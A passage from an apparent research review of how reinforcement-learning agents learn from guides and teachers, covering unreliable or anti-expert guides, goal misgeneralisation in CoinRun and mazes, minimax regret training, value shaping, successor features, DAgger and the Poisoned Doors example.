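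Noisy guides complicate the design further. The agent should keep following a guide that moves erratically towards the correct sphere, even if the erratic movement sometimes leads to a penalty, and should stop following one that is heading for the wrong sphere. If most of the imperfect guides in training were anti-experts, the agent might learn to abandon a guide after any penalty, and so fail to benefit from noisy guides that are heading for the correct sphere.

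The automatic curriculum would also need to change. It makes tasks harder when the agent's CT score is high and easier when the score is low. An agent that rightly ignores a bad guide gets the same reward with and without it, so its CT in those episodes is zero. If the curriculum also controlled the share of bad guides, it would respond to these low scores by reducing the share again, even though the agent had acted correctly.

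### Guides that make mistakes while they explore

The experiments of Ndousse and colleagues come closest to the proposed training. Their guides had to discover the order of the tiles in every episode, so the same guide was unreliable early in each episode and reliable later.

The successful learners waited while the guides explored, then followed them. Ndousse and colleagues describe this as following selectively, when it is rewarding. Behavioural cloning cannot produce such a policy because it also copies the guide's mistakes.

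This is evidence for the DeepMind proposal, since the learners trained with guides that made errors and learned to follow them only under certain conditions. But those conditions may have been very simple. With three tiles, a competent guide needs at most one mistake to find the order, because a wrong second tile leaves only one possibility. A learner could do well by waiting until the guide had visited a few tiles, without judging whether the guide was right. This rule would not protect the learner from a guide that stays wrong for the whole episode.

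In another experiment, Ndousse and colleagues replaced the near-optimal guides with less skilled ones and froze their weights so that they did not improve during training. Learners trained alongside these guides still did better than agents trained alone, but they scored lower than learners with near-optimal guides. Only one of the five training runs produced a learner that beat its guides, whereas most runs with near-optimal guides did.

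The lower success rate is notable because an imperfect guide should be easier to beat. The agent possibly gains less from watching such a guide because it spends more of the episode making mistakes and less showing the correct order. With only five runs in each group, though, the difference could be due to chance. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about one time in four if three of the five runs with near-optimal guides succeeded, and about one time in ten if four did.

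The imperfect guides still earned reward for the same order as the learners, as did the noisy bot in the sphere task. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a learner would reject a capable guide with a different aim, which the paper leaves to future work.

The same experiments produced agents that could serve as persistently bad guides. When Ndousse and colleagues moved the experts from the three-tile game to the four-tile game, they repeatedly entered tiles in the wrong order and received large negative scores. The social learners did well in the four-tile game, but they had guides suited to it. Pairing these learners with the three-tile experts would test whether they can abandon a guide that keeps making mistakes, and no one would have to script an anti-expert. The paper does not describe such a test.

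### How a success cue can mislead

The colour of each agent in Goal Cycle gave the learners another possible way to tell when a guide was worth following. The colour depends on a running total c, which Ndousse and colleagues define as

c_t = 0.99 c_{t−1} + r_t if the reward r_t is zero or positive

c_t = 0 if r_t is negative

The share of blue in the agent's colour is 1/(1 + e^(−c_t)), and the rest is red. An agent with c = 0 is half blue by this formula, although the paper describes it as red. One reward raises the share of blue to 73%, and a second reward ten steps later raises it to 87%. Episodes last about 250 steps, and without further rewards c halves about every 69 steps, so the colour reflects recent rather than total success.

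If the learners used this cue, they could have waited for a guide to turn blue, which usually happens once it has found the order and begun to collect rewards. But even in this game, colour is an imperfect sign of what a guide knows. The first tile always gives +1, so an agent that knows nothing turns bluer as soon as it touches any tile. In the three-tile game, one mistake reveals the order to the guide, but the penalty for that mistake removes all its extra blue.

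A guide with different aims would be a more serious problem. The colour shows how well a guide is doing by its own reward, which is useful in Goal Cycle only because every agent earns reward for visiting the tiles in the same order. If one guide earned reward for the reverse order, it would turn blue by following that order, while a learner that followed it would collect penalties. The more capable this guide was, the bluer it would become, so a learner that chose its guides by colour would prefer the most harmful one.

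A cue that scored the guide by the learner's reward would not have this flaw. The scores shown to human players in the sphere task are such a cue, since the same rules apply to everyone and an anti-expert's score would fall steadily. In most settings nobody calculates such a score. The learner can still find out what the guide's actions are worth by following for a step or two and observing its own reward, but it will occasionally be penalised for doing so.

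Ndousse and colleagues suggest that future learners might predict another agent's performance when no cue is visible. This would have the same weakness as the colour cue unless the learner predicted the reward it would itself get by following that agent.

### What CoinRun showed about varied training

CoinRun provides the clearest early evidence that more varied training can correct a misgeneralised goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents generally still ran to the right-hand end, although only the coin earned reward.

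The researchers then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They counted how often an agent missed the coin but reached the end, and separately how often it died or got stuck, to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. They found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels "greatly improved" the agents' choice of goal, and that larger shares helped further. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* cites this as a case in which 2% prevented the failure, a slightly stronger claim than the original.

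Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time moving the coin in every training level, but only within the last 20% of the level's length. Agents trained this way also collected coins placed anywhere else. Agents trained with a fixed coin scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not, so they seem to have picked up most of their coins by accident.

A similar change worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept using the location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. The amount of variety an agent needs differs even between two simple games by the same researchers, so we can't use the 2% from CoinRun to estimate how many bad guides would be enough.

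Following the CoinRun result, researchers could train agents beside guides that have swapped two neighbouring spheres, and then test the agents with the anti-expert to see whether small errors in training prepare them for large ones. This may be harder than in CoinRun, where the agent can see the coin directly. An agent with a guide has to infer from its own penalties that the guide is wrong. It must also be able to find the order by itself once it leaves the guide, whereas a CoinRun agent that stops running to the wall already has the skill it needs to reach the coin.

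### From average return to worst-case regret

Instead of choosing a share of informative episodes in advance, a training method can look for episodes in which the current policy does badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a way to do this. Standard training tries to maximise the average return over a fixed mix of levels, where a level is one particular version of the task, such as a maze with the cheese in a certain place. If V(π; θ) is the return that policy π can expect in level θ, the regret in that level is

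G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible:

minimise over π: max over θ of G(π; θ)

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a policy loses the full amount in one level out of a hundred. This lowers its average return by only 0.01 but gives it a worst-case regret of 1. Ordinary training can therefore easily neglect bad guides when they are rare, but their rarity has no effect on the minimax objective.

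Minimising regret also has an advantage over the more familiar approach of maximising the worst-case return. If walls block the cheese completely in one maze, every policy scores zero there, so the worst-case return is zero for every policy and improving in other mazes does not raise it. Regret in the blocked maze is also zero, because no policy could do better, so training on regret focuses on levels where improvement is possible.

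The paper proves that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable value, its average return after deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever the new mix of levels. In the simple case where a policy can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero loses at most ε in any level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix.

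The theorem requires that training can choose from every level the agent may meet after deployment. Training must also be able to run the rare levels, and the reward must be correct in them too. The basic version assumes that the search always finds the worst mix of levels for the current policy. If the search falls short, the guarantee weakens in proportion. A modified version covers agents that cannot observe everything, but it has to allow for regret that no single policy could avoid.

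Nobody needs to know in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn or which levels would reveal it. However, the theorem applies to policies that come close to optimising the minimax objective, and it does not guarantee that any practical algorithm will find one.

### How the search finds rare levels

The researchers tried two practical versions of the search. One, prioritised level replay, keeps a store of levels and alternates between two steps. In one step, it draws new levels from the ordinary training mix, estimates the current policy's regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates. In the other, it trains the policy on stored levels and updates their estimates.

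In an invented example, a store has room for 1,000 levels, and 1% of the levels in the training mix separate the intended goal from a substitute. After 100,000 draws, the search has drawn about 1,000 such levels. If a policy that pursues the substitute has higher regret on these levels than on others, they can fill the entire store. The policy then trains mainly on levels that made up only 1% of the original mix. As it learns to pursue the intended goal, its regret on them falls and other levels can replace them.

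The other method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to levels from the store and keeps the altered versions if their estimated regret is high. It can therefore produce many variants of a rare level that has appeared only once. In the main experiments, the changes could not turn an uninformative level into an informative one.

Both methods need an estimate of the best return possible in a level. One estimator used the highest return the agent had achieved there. The other calculated the true maximum with an algorithm written for each game, which is seldom possible outside simple simulations.

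In the three grid-world games, regret-based training usually selected informative levels more often than their share of the mix and prevented failures that occurred under ordinary training. In the game where cheese usually lies in a corner of the maze, ordinary training needed about 10% informative levels, while every regret-based version succeeded with 1%. ACCEL with the calculated maximum was robust in all three games at every positive share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

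Every version that relied on the initial mix of levels failed when the mix contained no informative levels, because the search had none to find. In further experiments, ACCEL could prevent this failure if its changes to levels could create informative ones.

In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the agent's own best result as its estimate of the highest possible return. Chests are scarce in that game's informative levels, so an agent seldom achieves a high return there by chance. The estimate therefore stayed too low, and so did the estimated regret. ACCEL's greater freedom then became a disadvantage because misleading estimates guided how it was used.

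### Choosing guides by their regret

None of these games contained a guide, so applying minimax regret to the sphere task is an extrapolation. The guide's route, noise and speed would become part of the level, and the search would look for guides with which the agent loses the most reward. This would reverse the emphasis of MEDAL-ADR's curriculum, which kept the agent on tasks where following was useful.

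The best possible return would be easy to estimate in the sphere task, because a scripted expert can run the same world and show what is achievable. Without such an expert, the failure with keys and chests could easily recur. If an agent always followed an anti-expert to a score of about −20, its best result would also be about −20. Its estimated regret would then be close to zero, and the search would discard the episodes the agent most needed.

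A less obvious difficulty is defining "best possible" when the correct order is hidden. In the previous section's invented example, blind following earns 10 with a good guide and −8 with a bad one, while checked following earns 9.5 and 3. Suppose a third policy, which ignores guides and searches alone, earns 5 either way. The benchmark could be an agent that knows the order and earns 10 in both cases, or one that knows only whether the guide is good, and so earns 10 with a good guide and 5 by searching alone when the guide is bad.

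| Policy | Return with good guide | Return with bad guide | Largest regret against an agent that knows the order | Largest regret against an agent that knows only the guide's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind following | 10 | −8 | 18 | 13 |
| Checked following | 9.5 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Ignoring the guide | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under the stricter comparison, the best of the three policies is to ignore every guide, even if only one guide in a thousand is bad. This would remove the dependence but give up nearly half of the return that a good guide makes possible. Under the other comparison, checked following is best. The choice of comparison looks like a technical detail, but it could determine whether regret-based training produces selective following or general distrust. The theorem's allowance for unavoidable regret does not determine which of these results, because it concerns how much an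 agent may lose, not whether it still learns from others.

The agent must also be able to improve in the episodes the search selects. If it cannot find the order by itself, its regret with bad guides will stay high, and the search may keep selecting episodes from which the agent learns nothing. The sphere agent that trained without a guide learned only to avoid the spheres, which shows that this could happen. Training would probably need to teach the agent to explore first, in small worlds with few spheres, and to keep including some good guides so that the agent still had a reason to follow them.

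Finally, the grid-world agents saw the whole maze at once, and the researchers replaced the recurrent part of a standard network with a layer without memory. An agent without memory can still see that the cheese has moved, but to recognise a bad guide it would have to connect several penalties with one route. Success in these games is therefore little evidence about whether the same training would teach selective following.

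### Asking a mentor

Training sometimes cannot include important situations because nobody can simulate or foresee them. For this case, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* cites 2024 work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that try to detect unfamiliar situations and can then ask an expert for the best action, at a penalty. Unlike an ordinary guide, this expert is consulted only when the agent is in doubt.

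The invented returns show when asking would pay. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that its guide is bad, and k the cost of a question that reveals the correct order. Blind following earns 10(1 − p) − 8p, or 10 − 18p, on average, while asking earns 10 − k. An agent whose only alternative is blind following should therefore ask if

p > k/18

With a penalty of 0.5 for asking, the threshold is a probability of about 2.8%. But an agent that has met only good guides may estimate p at or near zero, and will then follow the anti-expert without asking unless something prompts it to doubt its guide.

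Shah and colleagues suggest that designers could keep several policies that all fit the training data, and defer to a human whenever the policies disagree. An agent made up of one blind follower and one checked follower would notice the disagreement after the first penalty. If all the policies had learned to follow blindly, however, they would make the same mistake without disagreeing. Shah and colleagues also note that requiring all the policies to agree may make the system too cautious to be useful, and that weighting them by probability makes the result depend heavily on the designer's initial assumptions.

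A model can keep asking questions even when it doesn't need the answers. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher tended to ask a question anyway, for instance "What's 6?" Every example included questions, so the examples did not show whether the computer should ask when it already had all the information.

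One objection to using a mentor is that it replaces one dependence with another. If the mentor is always available, right and easy to consult, training gives an agent as little incentive to develop its own judgement as it gave Ndousse and colleagues' learner when guides were present in every episode. The agent may then fail when the mentor leaves, makes a mistake or starts pursuing a different goal.

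The objection is sound, but its strength depends on how the learner uses the mentor. A designer can select and monitor one mentor more easily than every agent the learner might encounter, and a penalty for each question encourages the learner to solve what it can alone. The learner can also check the mentor's advice against its own reward, as it should have done with the guide. To learn to do this, it would need to train with a mentor that is sometimes absent and sometimes wrong. The sphere agent's developers proposed the same remedy for guides.

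## Learning values and aims from others instead of copying their actions

Training beside unreliable guides can change when a learner follows, but what the learner takes from its guide can also be changed. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) compares three accounts of what happens when a learner observes a choice. Under action bias, the learner becomes more likely to choose the same option next time, but its own estimate of each option's value does not change. Under value shaping, the learner raises its estimate for the option the guide chose, as if the choice were a reward. Under goal inference, the learner builds a separate model of what the guide values and consults it when choosing.

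### Two update rules and a guide that changes course

Let Q be the learner's estimate of an option's value, and π the probability that it chooses the option. After its own choice c brings reward r, the learner updates

Q(c) ← Q(c) + α[r − Q(c)]

where the learning rate α sets the size of the step. If the guide chooses option d, value shaping applies almost the same rule, with a reward of 1 that nobody received:

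Q(d) ← Q(d) + α[1 − Q(d)]

Action bias changes only the probability:

π(d) ← π(d) + α[1 − π(d)]

In the standard version, the learner recalculates π from Q before each such step, so the bias does not build up and is gone after the next choice.

In an invented example, lever A always gives a reward of +1 and lever B always gives −1. The learner starts with both values at zero, and every α is 0.3. Before any bias is applied, it chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3[Q(A) − Q(B)])). The guide chooses A three times and then switches to B.

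| Moment | Chance of A under action bias | Chance of A under value shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| Guide has chosen A three times | 65% | 88% |
| Guide has then chosen B once | 35% | 74% |
| Guide has chosen B three times | 35% | 50% |
| Learner tries B and loses a point | 71% | 82% |
| Guide chooses B again | 50% | 68% |

The action-biased learner switches as soon as its guide does, while the value-shaping learner is slower to change because it still has the value it stored for A. If the guide had left after its three correct choices, the value-shaping learner would have stayed at 88% and the action-biased one would have returned to 50%.

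Value shaping does not protect the learner from a guide that stays wrong. If the learner only watches, three more choices of B by the guide reduce the learner's chance of choosing A to 34%. It needs its own penalties to correct this. The same inertia would hurt the learner if the guide had switched because the levers' payouts had changed.

Inferring the guide's goals could help here, but only if the learner keeps those goals separate from its own. It might then conclude that the guide now values B and still choose A itself. In the version that Najar and colleagues tested, the learner uses the guide's inferred values to bias its own choice, so it would still be drawn towards B.

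### Copying and value shaping in a simulated maze

*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, the 2026 simulation study that removed an expert and swapped two rewards, compared action bias with value shaping over longer sequences of moves. Each board is a 10-by-10 grid made of four quadrants, which can be rotated and rearranged into 6,144 layouts. Each quadrant has one reward site, and the four sites give average rewards of 0, 25, 50 and 75. The learner has up to 40 moves to find a reward and loses a point for each move that doesn't reach one. It spends ten episodes with an expert that already knows the board, then ten alone.

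The value-shaping learners added a bonus to each action they saw the expert take in a given square. The action-biased learners mixed their own policy with a rule to move towards the expert's last observed position, so they copied the expert's positions more than its actions. Both kinds had a model-free version, which stored only the values of actions, and a model-based version, which also learned where each move leads and used this map to update its values from remembered moves.

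While the expert was present, all the social learners did better than the best solitary learner, and both value-shaping learners reached the expert's level. After the expert left, the value-shaping learners kept their performance. The model-free action-biased learner fell below the model-free learner that had never seen an expert. The model-based action-biased learner kept improving and overtook both value-shaping learners.

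The researchers suggest that action-biased learners had seen little of the board beyond the expert's routes. A learner with a map could make up for this by planning, but one with only a table of values could not. *Social learning through associative processes* describes a similar limit in animals, where a learner that has come to respond to another animal's presence does not make that response when alone.

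The researchers swapped two rewards when the expert left, which at first lowered the scores of every learner except the model-free solitary one. The swap made some of the value-shaping learners' boosted estimates misleading, but all the model-based learners recovered. In a third experiment, the researchers moved the starting squares instead, and the model-free action-biased learner's scores collapsed again. They ran 1,000 simulations of each experiment, so its repeated failure is unlikely to be due to chance. However, this learner also ignored walls when it judged its distance from the expert, which may have contributed.

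How the researchers tuned the learners also matters. They chose the social learners' settings, including how strongly to copy, to maximise reward in the ten episodes with the expert. When they also tuned the learning rates this way, the resulting rates were so low that they suppressed individual learning, and the learners did badly alone. The researchers therefore fixed the rates at those of the solitary learners. Ndousse and colleagues' Goal Cycle learner had likewise lost its solo skill while training rewarded only its performance beside guides.

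The learners also kept updating their values after the expert left, whereas the sphere agent's weights were fixed during its tests. No simulated learner inferred the expert's aims, so the study cannot show whether doing so would have been worth the extra computation.

### What people take from other people's choices

Najar and colleagues tested the three accounts in people. Their participants, 24 in one experiment and 44 in another, repeatedly chose between two symbols that won or lost a point with fixed probabilities. Between their own choices, they saw another player's choices but not the results. A computer secretly generated these choices. The skilled player picked the better symbol 80% of the time and the unskilled player 20%, so the unskilled player is a fairly close counterpart of the anti-expert.

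Value shaping best explained the choices of people who had a skilled guide. The strongest evidence is that a demonstration influenced the second choice after it about as much as the first, whereas action bias predicts that the effect fades. Value shaping also best fitted the data from 302 people in an earlier experiment by other researchers.

People who saw an unskilled guide mostly behaved as if they had ignored it. But in the second experiment, they chose the better symbol about 4 percentage points less often with the guide than without it, while people with a skilled guide did about 5 points better.

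As participants never saw the guide's results, they must have judged it in some other way. Najar and colleagues propose that people trust a guide who agrees with them. In their model, the learning rate for imitation, αᵢ, starts at zero and changes with every demonstration:

αᵢ ← αᵢ + αₘ(τ − αᵢ)

Here τ is 1 if the guide chose the option that the learner currently rates higher and 0 if not, and αₘ sets how fast trust changes. This model fitted the data better than one with a fixed rate of imitation. But it works only for a learner whose own values are roughly right. A learner with wrong values would distrust a good guide, and one that got its values mostly from its guide would find that the guide agreed with it whether or not the guide was right.

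Researchers dispute whether observed choices act like rewards. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, had 359 people gamble in groups of three. Everyone saw what both options had paid, so the others' choices added no information about the outcome. People were still more likely to stay with a losing option if the whole group had chosen it. If agreement were rewarding, they should have come to like the background colours that appeared when the group agreed. They did not, although winning money did make them like the accompanying colours more. A model in which people copied choices without treating agreement as a reward fitted better.

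The two studies disagree less than it seems. Mauter and Liljeholm's copying model has its own learning rate, so it differs from the momentary bias that Najar and colleagues rejected. Copying could last without feeling like a reward. Najar and colleagues also acknowledge that in a task with single choices, a bonus has the same effect whether it is added to the reward, the value or the policy.

### Learning from reward whether to follow

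Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, tested an account in which a person's own reward determines how much weight other people's choices get. A learner values an option by

Q = s_own × w_own + s_others × w_others

where s_own describes the option itself, such as its colour, and s_others is the share of other people choosing it. The learner adjusts both weights w after each reward. If following others pays, w_others becomes positive, and if it brings losses, w_others can become negative, so that the learner does the opposite of what others do.

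Their six experiments with 1,941 people support this. In one, the majority's choice was usually the better option for half the participants and the worse one for the rest. On the first trial with two new options, 92% of the first group followed the majority, compared with 30% of the second. The habit also carried over to a different task, in which people estimated the number of items on a screen and could revise their estimate after seeing someone else's. The model explained people's choices better than either action bias or value shaping.

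This is close to what the sphere agent lacked, a way for its own penalties to reduce its guide's influence. But people whose guides had always been right also carried their trust into a new situation, where the majority's choice gave no information about the reward.

Another experiment shows how a reliable guide can reduce what someone learns for themselves. People learned about one pair of colours while seeing helpful choices by others, and about another pair alone. They chose the better colour equally often in both cases. But when the researchers later had them choose between the two better colours without social information, they preferred the one they had learned about alone. The model predicts this because the same prediction error updates both weights. If other people's choices already predict the reward, little error remains for learning about the colour.

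### Separating what a guide knows from what it wants

A guide with different aims may still know useful things, such as how to get around an obstacle. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, designed an agent to use this knowledge without adopting the aims. They describe the reward for an action as features of the world multiplied by preference weights:

R(s, a) = Φ(s, a) · w

In a grid world of coloured coins, Φ might record whether the agent has just collected a red or a green coin. All agents share Φ, but each has its own w. The successor features Ψ then add up what a policy π will encounter later, with discount factor γ:

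Ψ(s, a) = expected sum of Φ₀ + γΦ₁ + γ²Φ₂ + …

An agent with weights w would therefore get a return of Ψ · w from a policy with successor features Ψ. Once the learner knows a guide's successor features, it can use its own weights to calculate the return it would get from the guide's behaviour.

Suppose two guides reach a crossroads. The first wants only red coins and would turn left, collecting three red and two green. The second would turn right and collect one green. A learner that wants only green coins values the left route at 2 and the right at 1, so it should follow the first guide, although they have no aims in common. If the learner also loses a point for each red coin, the left route is worth −1 and the right is still worth 1, so it should turn right.

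The learner doesn't know Φ, Ψ or the guides' weights at first. It sees only each guide's states and actions, with a label for which guide produced them. Inverse temporal-difference learning recovers the missing quantities in two alternating steps. It first fits Ψₖ and wₖ for guide k so that they explain the guide's choices, assuming that better actions are exponentially more likely:

πₖ(a | s) ∝ exp(Ψₖ(s, a) · wₖ)

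It then looks for features that are consistent with these successor features from one step to the next:

Φ(s, a) ≈ Ψₖ(s, a) − γΨₖ(s′, a′)

Ordinary temporal-difference learning would start from known features and calculate Ψ, so this reverses the usual direction. Meanwhile, the learner fits its own weights to its own rewards by making Φ · w_own as close as possible to r. To act, it compares all the guides' successor features and its own, and chooses

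the action a with the highest Ψ(s, a) · w_own

This rule does not use the guides' weights. If a guide's behaviour looks worthless by the learner's standards, the learner can use its own policy instead.

Filos and colleagues tested their method in a driving simulator. When the other cars had the same goal as the learner, pure imitation learned fastest, but their method was competitive. When the other cars stood still and the learner had to accelerate, imitation did very badly and their method did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. When the drivers had varied preferences, their method did better than every alternative. It also did best in FruitBot, a game in which the learner should collect fruit and avoid other objects. One of its three guides avoided fruit and collected the other objects, one collected everything, and one acted at random.

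In the coin world, the learner could quickly change its aims. After training with guides that collected red or green coins, it received new tasks that rewarded or penalised the two colours in different combinations. It estimated the new weights and reached the maximum score in all four tasks after one episode. An imitation method used for comparison still failed three of them after one episode and needed 100 episodes to catch up. However, each result comes from only three runs.

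### When the learner misreads a guide's aims

A mistake about a guide's weights can mislead the learner even though the learner acts by its own weights. The learner can infer only the product Ψₖ · wₖ from the guide's choices, so a wrong wₖ can come with a wrong Ψₖ that explains the same choices. Suppose red and green coins always lie together in the demonstrations. A guide that seeks red then behaves like one that seeks green. If the learner infers that the guide seeks green, it may predict that the guide's behaviour leads to green coins even where the colours are apart, and follow it to red ones. The learner's own rewards can correct this error, but only after the learner has acted on it.

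Filos and colleagues prove a limit on how much return such errors can cost:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [φ_max × distance to the nearest guide's weights + 2δ_r + ‖w_own‖δ_Ψ + δ_r/(1 − γ)]

where φ_max is the largest size of the features, δ_r the error in modelling rewards and δ_Ψ the error in the successor features. With γ = 0.9 and weights of length 1, an error of 0.1 in the successor features can cost up to 2 units of return. To reduce the risk of overestimating a guide, the agent keeps two estimates of each set of successor features and acts on the more pessimistic view.

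Inferring aims was much harder in some environments than in others. The researchers trained new agents on the rewards they had inferred from guides. At a simulated roundabout, these agents reached 92% of the return of agents trained on the true rewards. They reached 77% in the coin world, but only 35% in FruitBot, where the input is an image.

The method also assumes that each guide has one fixed set of weights. If a guide changed its aims without a new label, the algorithm would fit the same weights to both kinds of behaviour. None of the experiments tested this. The sphere agent did not have the guide's actions as data, so the method would need changes before that agent could use it.

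### A leader whose goal is supposed to change

Sometimes the learner should change its behaviour when its guide does. *ColorGrid* (2025) presents a game in which a follower assists a leader on a 32-by-32 grid with blocks of three colours. One colour earns a reward and the others a penalty, which both agents receive whenever either enters a block. The rewarded colour changes about every 48 steps. Only the leader knows which colour is rewarded, so the follower has to infer it from what the leader collects.

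The researchers used independent PPO, in which each agent learns with its own network, to train followers alongside a skilled leader with fixed weights. They varied the reward for the right colour and kept the penalty at −1.

| Reward for right colour | Average reward for a random block | Share of correct guesses needed to break even | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +0.67 | 20% | Collect every block, whatever its colour |
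| +2 | 0 | 33% | Often collect the right colour, with mistakes |
| +1 | −0.33 | 50% | Avoid all blocks |

An untrained follower picks the right colour a third of the time. With a reward of +4, guessing gained points on average, so the follower had little reason to watch the leader. With a reward of +1, guessing lost points, and the follower stopped collecting before it learned that the leader's choices were informative. It could still share in the leader's rewards while doing nothing.

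A much simpler, scripted follower scored well above all the trained followers, which shows that better play was possible. It went to the nearest block of whatever colour the leader had collected last. This is almost pure action copying, and it works because the leader is always right. The trained followers' results come from a single seed each, so they may not be typical.

Raising the penalty gradually and training the network to predict the rewarded colour made learning easier. With both changes, agents reached an average total of 48.8, compared with −1.0 with neither, but the follower in those runs was told the colour. When it had to infer the colour, it again stopped collecting once the penalty rose, even though the researchers had also added an incentive for the two agents to keep apart. Starting from a network trained with full information gave better scores than starting from scratch.

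Changing how often the rewarded colour switched made little difference, even when it never switched. The main obstacle therefore seems to have been learning to use the leader at all, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether a competent follower could keep up with a changing goal.

A follower should switch from red blocks to blue ones when its leader does, but the sphere agent should have stayed on its course when its guide took a new route. The learner has to check its own reward to tell the two cases apart, as with any misdirected guide. *ColorGrid* suggests inferring the leader's reward function during play as a next step, but does not test it.

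## Moving from a teacher's actions to the environment's reward

Papers usually call a guide a teacher when the learner is trained to copy its actions. The teacher's actions suited its own skill and knowledge, and the learner can't tell from imitation alone which of them also suit it.

### Compounding errors and DAgger

Behavioural cloning trains the learner on situations its teacher reached, but after training the learner's own actions determine what it sees next. A cloned driver that drifts towards the edge of the road gets a view that a competent teacher never had, so it is likely to make another mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain how quickly these mistakes can add up in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

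Let an episode last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the chance that the learner departs from the teacher's action in a situation the teacher would reach. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps after it, so

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost could be as high as 10, although the learner copies its teacher correctly 99.9% of the time on the teacher's own route. In some tasks the cost really does grow with T².

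Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data from the situations the learner reaches. After ordinary cloning, it runs the learner, records what the teacher would have done in each situation, adds these answers to the data, retrains on everything and repeats. Let u be the largest extra cost one mistake can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The total extra cost is then roughly uTε plus a constant, with ε now measured on situations from the learner's own runs. With u = 2, the first term is 0.2 in the example above. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

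DAgger needs a teacher that can answer questions throughout training, and the learner still copies that teacher's mistakes.

### Poisoned Doors

A teacher that performs well can still be a poor one to imitate. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) study teachers with privileged information, such as a navigation program that reads the full map while the learner sees only what is nearby. They use "imitation gap" to mean the difference between the teacher's policy and the imitator's, not the resulting loss of return.

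Many states s can look the same to the learner. If they all produce the observation o, the cloning loss is smallest when

π_learner(a | o) = average of π_teacher(a | s) over all s that look like o

Perfect imitation therefore gives the learner the average of the teacher's choices, which can be a policy that no sensible agent would follow.

In the Poisoned Doors example, an agent chooses one of N doors. Door 1 has a code that never changes. Entering it correctly earns 1, and a wrong code earns 0. The other doors open freely. One of them, drawn at random each episode, is worth +2, and the rest are worth −2. The teacher knows which door is worth +2 and always opens it. The learner doesn't know, so it copies the teacher by opening one of the N − 1 unlocked doors at random. Its expected return is

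2 × 1/(N − 1) − 2 × (N − 2)/(N − 1) = −2(N − 3)/(N − 1)

| Number of doors | Teacher | Perfect imitator | Door 1 with the right code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.67 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | −1.6 | 1 |

Door 1 is the best choice for anyone who doesn't know where the prize is, but it never appears in the demonstrations because the teacher always has a better option. Switching to reward after cloning doesn't easily fix this. The learner first has to unlearn the behaviour it cloned and then find the code by chance, so Weihs and colleagues consider it worse off in this example than a learner that never had a teacher.

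They tested the version with four doors and a ten-digit code. Each digit is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 59,049 possible codes. Pure imitation earned −0.59, slightly above the theoretical −0.67, perhaps because the reported figure is for the best of ten randomly chosen training settings. Reinforcement learning alone earned 0, the return for choosing door 1 and getting the code wrong.

### Teachers never show how to find out

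Weihs and colleagues also describe a corridor with the goal at one end and the agent starting in the middle. The teacher knows which end to walk to. A learner that can see only one cell ahead would do best to pick a direction, walk until it sees an end and turn back if the goal isn't there. An imitator instead moves left or right at random until it sees an end. If each end is ten cells away, the imitator would take an average of 91 steps to reach the goal, compared with 19 for the best strategy.

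In a two-dimensional version, learners cloned from teachers with the same field of view as their own came close to the best possible result. Teachers that could see even slightly further than their learners produced much worse learners, although the largest differences in field of view did not always produce the worst ones.

Sometimes the learner must do something the teacher never needs to do. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze called Tiger Door, in which a goal and a trap swap places at random. The teacher sees both and goes straight to the goal. The learner sees neither until it touches a button elsewhere in the maze. A cloned learner follows the teacher's path to the last fork and then guesses, so it reaches the goal half the time. It never learns to use the button because no demonstration includes it.

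Memory can make up for the learner knowing less than its teacher if the learner's ordinary movements reveal the missing information. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) gives the example of Rapid Motor Adaptation, in which the learner uses its recent observations to infer the simulator settings that its teacher receives directly. In Tiger Door, memory becomes useful only after the learner has touched the button, so the learner needs a reason other than imitation to touch it.

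### A teacher term that fades

The simplest way to supply that reason is to train on both imitation and reward, and reduce the weight of imitation over time. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the loss

L = L_RL + λ_k H(π_teacher, π_learner)

L_RL is an ordinary reinforcement learning loss, H is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the learner's action probabilities, and λ_k is the weight on imitation at training step k. The learner chooses all the actions, and the teacher's network computes its own action probabilities from the same observations. Once λ_k reaches zero, the learner trains only on the reinforcement learning loss.

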